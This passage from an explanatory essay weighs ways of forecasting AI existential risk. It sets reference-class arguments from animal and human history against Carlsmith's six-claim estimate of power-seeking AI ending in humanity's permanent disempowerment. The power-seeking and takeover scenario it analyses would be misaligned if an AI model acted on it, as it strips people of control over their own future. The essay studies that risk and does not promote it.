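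A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century gives a rough idea of the effect on forecasts. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If 1,000 species survived contact with a stronger party and all counted separately, the next would have a 99.9% chance of surviving. If they count as only two cases, the chance is 75%. Applied to the seven great apes, all of which are threatened, the rule gives an 89% chance that the next species will be threatened, but only about 73% after the same correction. The correction therefore lowers confidence in both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

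One objection is that humanity is not a single agent. Jain monks sweep the ground before them to avoid crushing insects, while Congolese miners ate gorillas. This variety is good evidence of how much people differ, but much weaker evidence of how other minds would behave, because all people have human brains and need food.

How much to discount the record also depends on how human an AI's motives would be. If training on human writing gave it something like a human outlook, it would partly belong in the same category as humans, and the record of human cruelty and kindness would be much better evidence of how it would act. Christiano was willing to draw a cautious inference from humans, the only kind of powerful mind anyone has observed, but Soares thinks an AI would probably be too different for that.

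A very high or very low estimate of the danger could still be correct, but the number of animal cases cannot justify confidence in it. Soares bases his estimate mainly on how developers train AI and how an AI would use resources.

### Arguing from mechanisms instead

Some writers would give up reference classes altogether and ask instead what an AI would want and be able to do. Engineers, similarly, judge a new kind of bridge by working out the loads it must carry, not by averaging how old bridges fared. Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that appeals to a reference class tend to end debates, because each side picks its own class and stops listening.

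Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in this way. He broke the danger into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AIs that plan well and outdo the best humans at important tasks (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
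4. Some will seek power in this way, with very harmful effects (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the numbers gives about 5%. Five years later, the first two claims look nearly certain, and setting both to 100% raises the result to about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The method's advantage is that a critic can say which claim is wrong. For example, someone who accepts that power is useful for many goals might still doubt that an AI would seek enough of it to disempower everyone, and would lower the fourth or fifth number.

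The main reply is that people who reason from the details of their own case are often overconfident. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. When asked about similar teams, one member recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. The team had not planned for the delays, which only the comparison with similar teams had suggested.

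Claims about mechanisms also need evidence, and when they concern how the strong treat the weak, most of that evidence comes from past cases, so the two methods overlap. A few well-matched cases can test a single step of an argument better than thousands of loosely related ones. For example, the two kinds of eastern gorilla count against any argument that assumes a gap in intelligence alone determines how the weaker side will fare.
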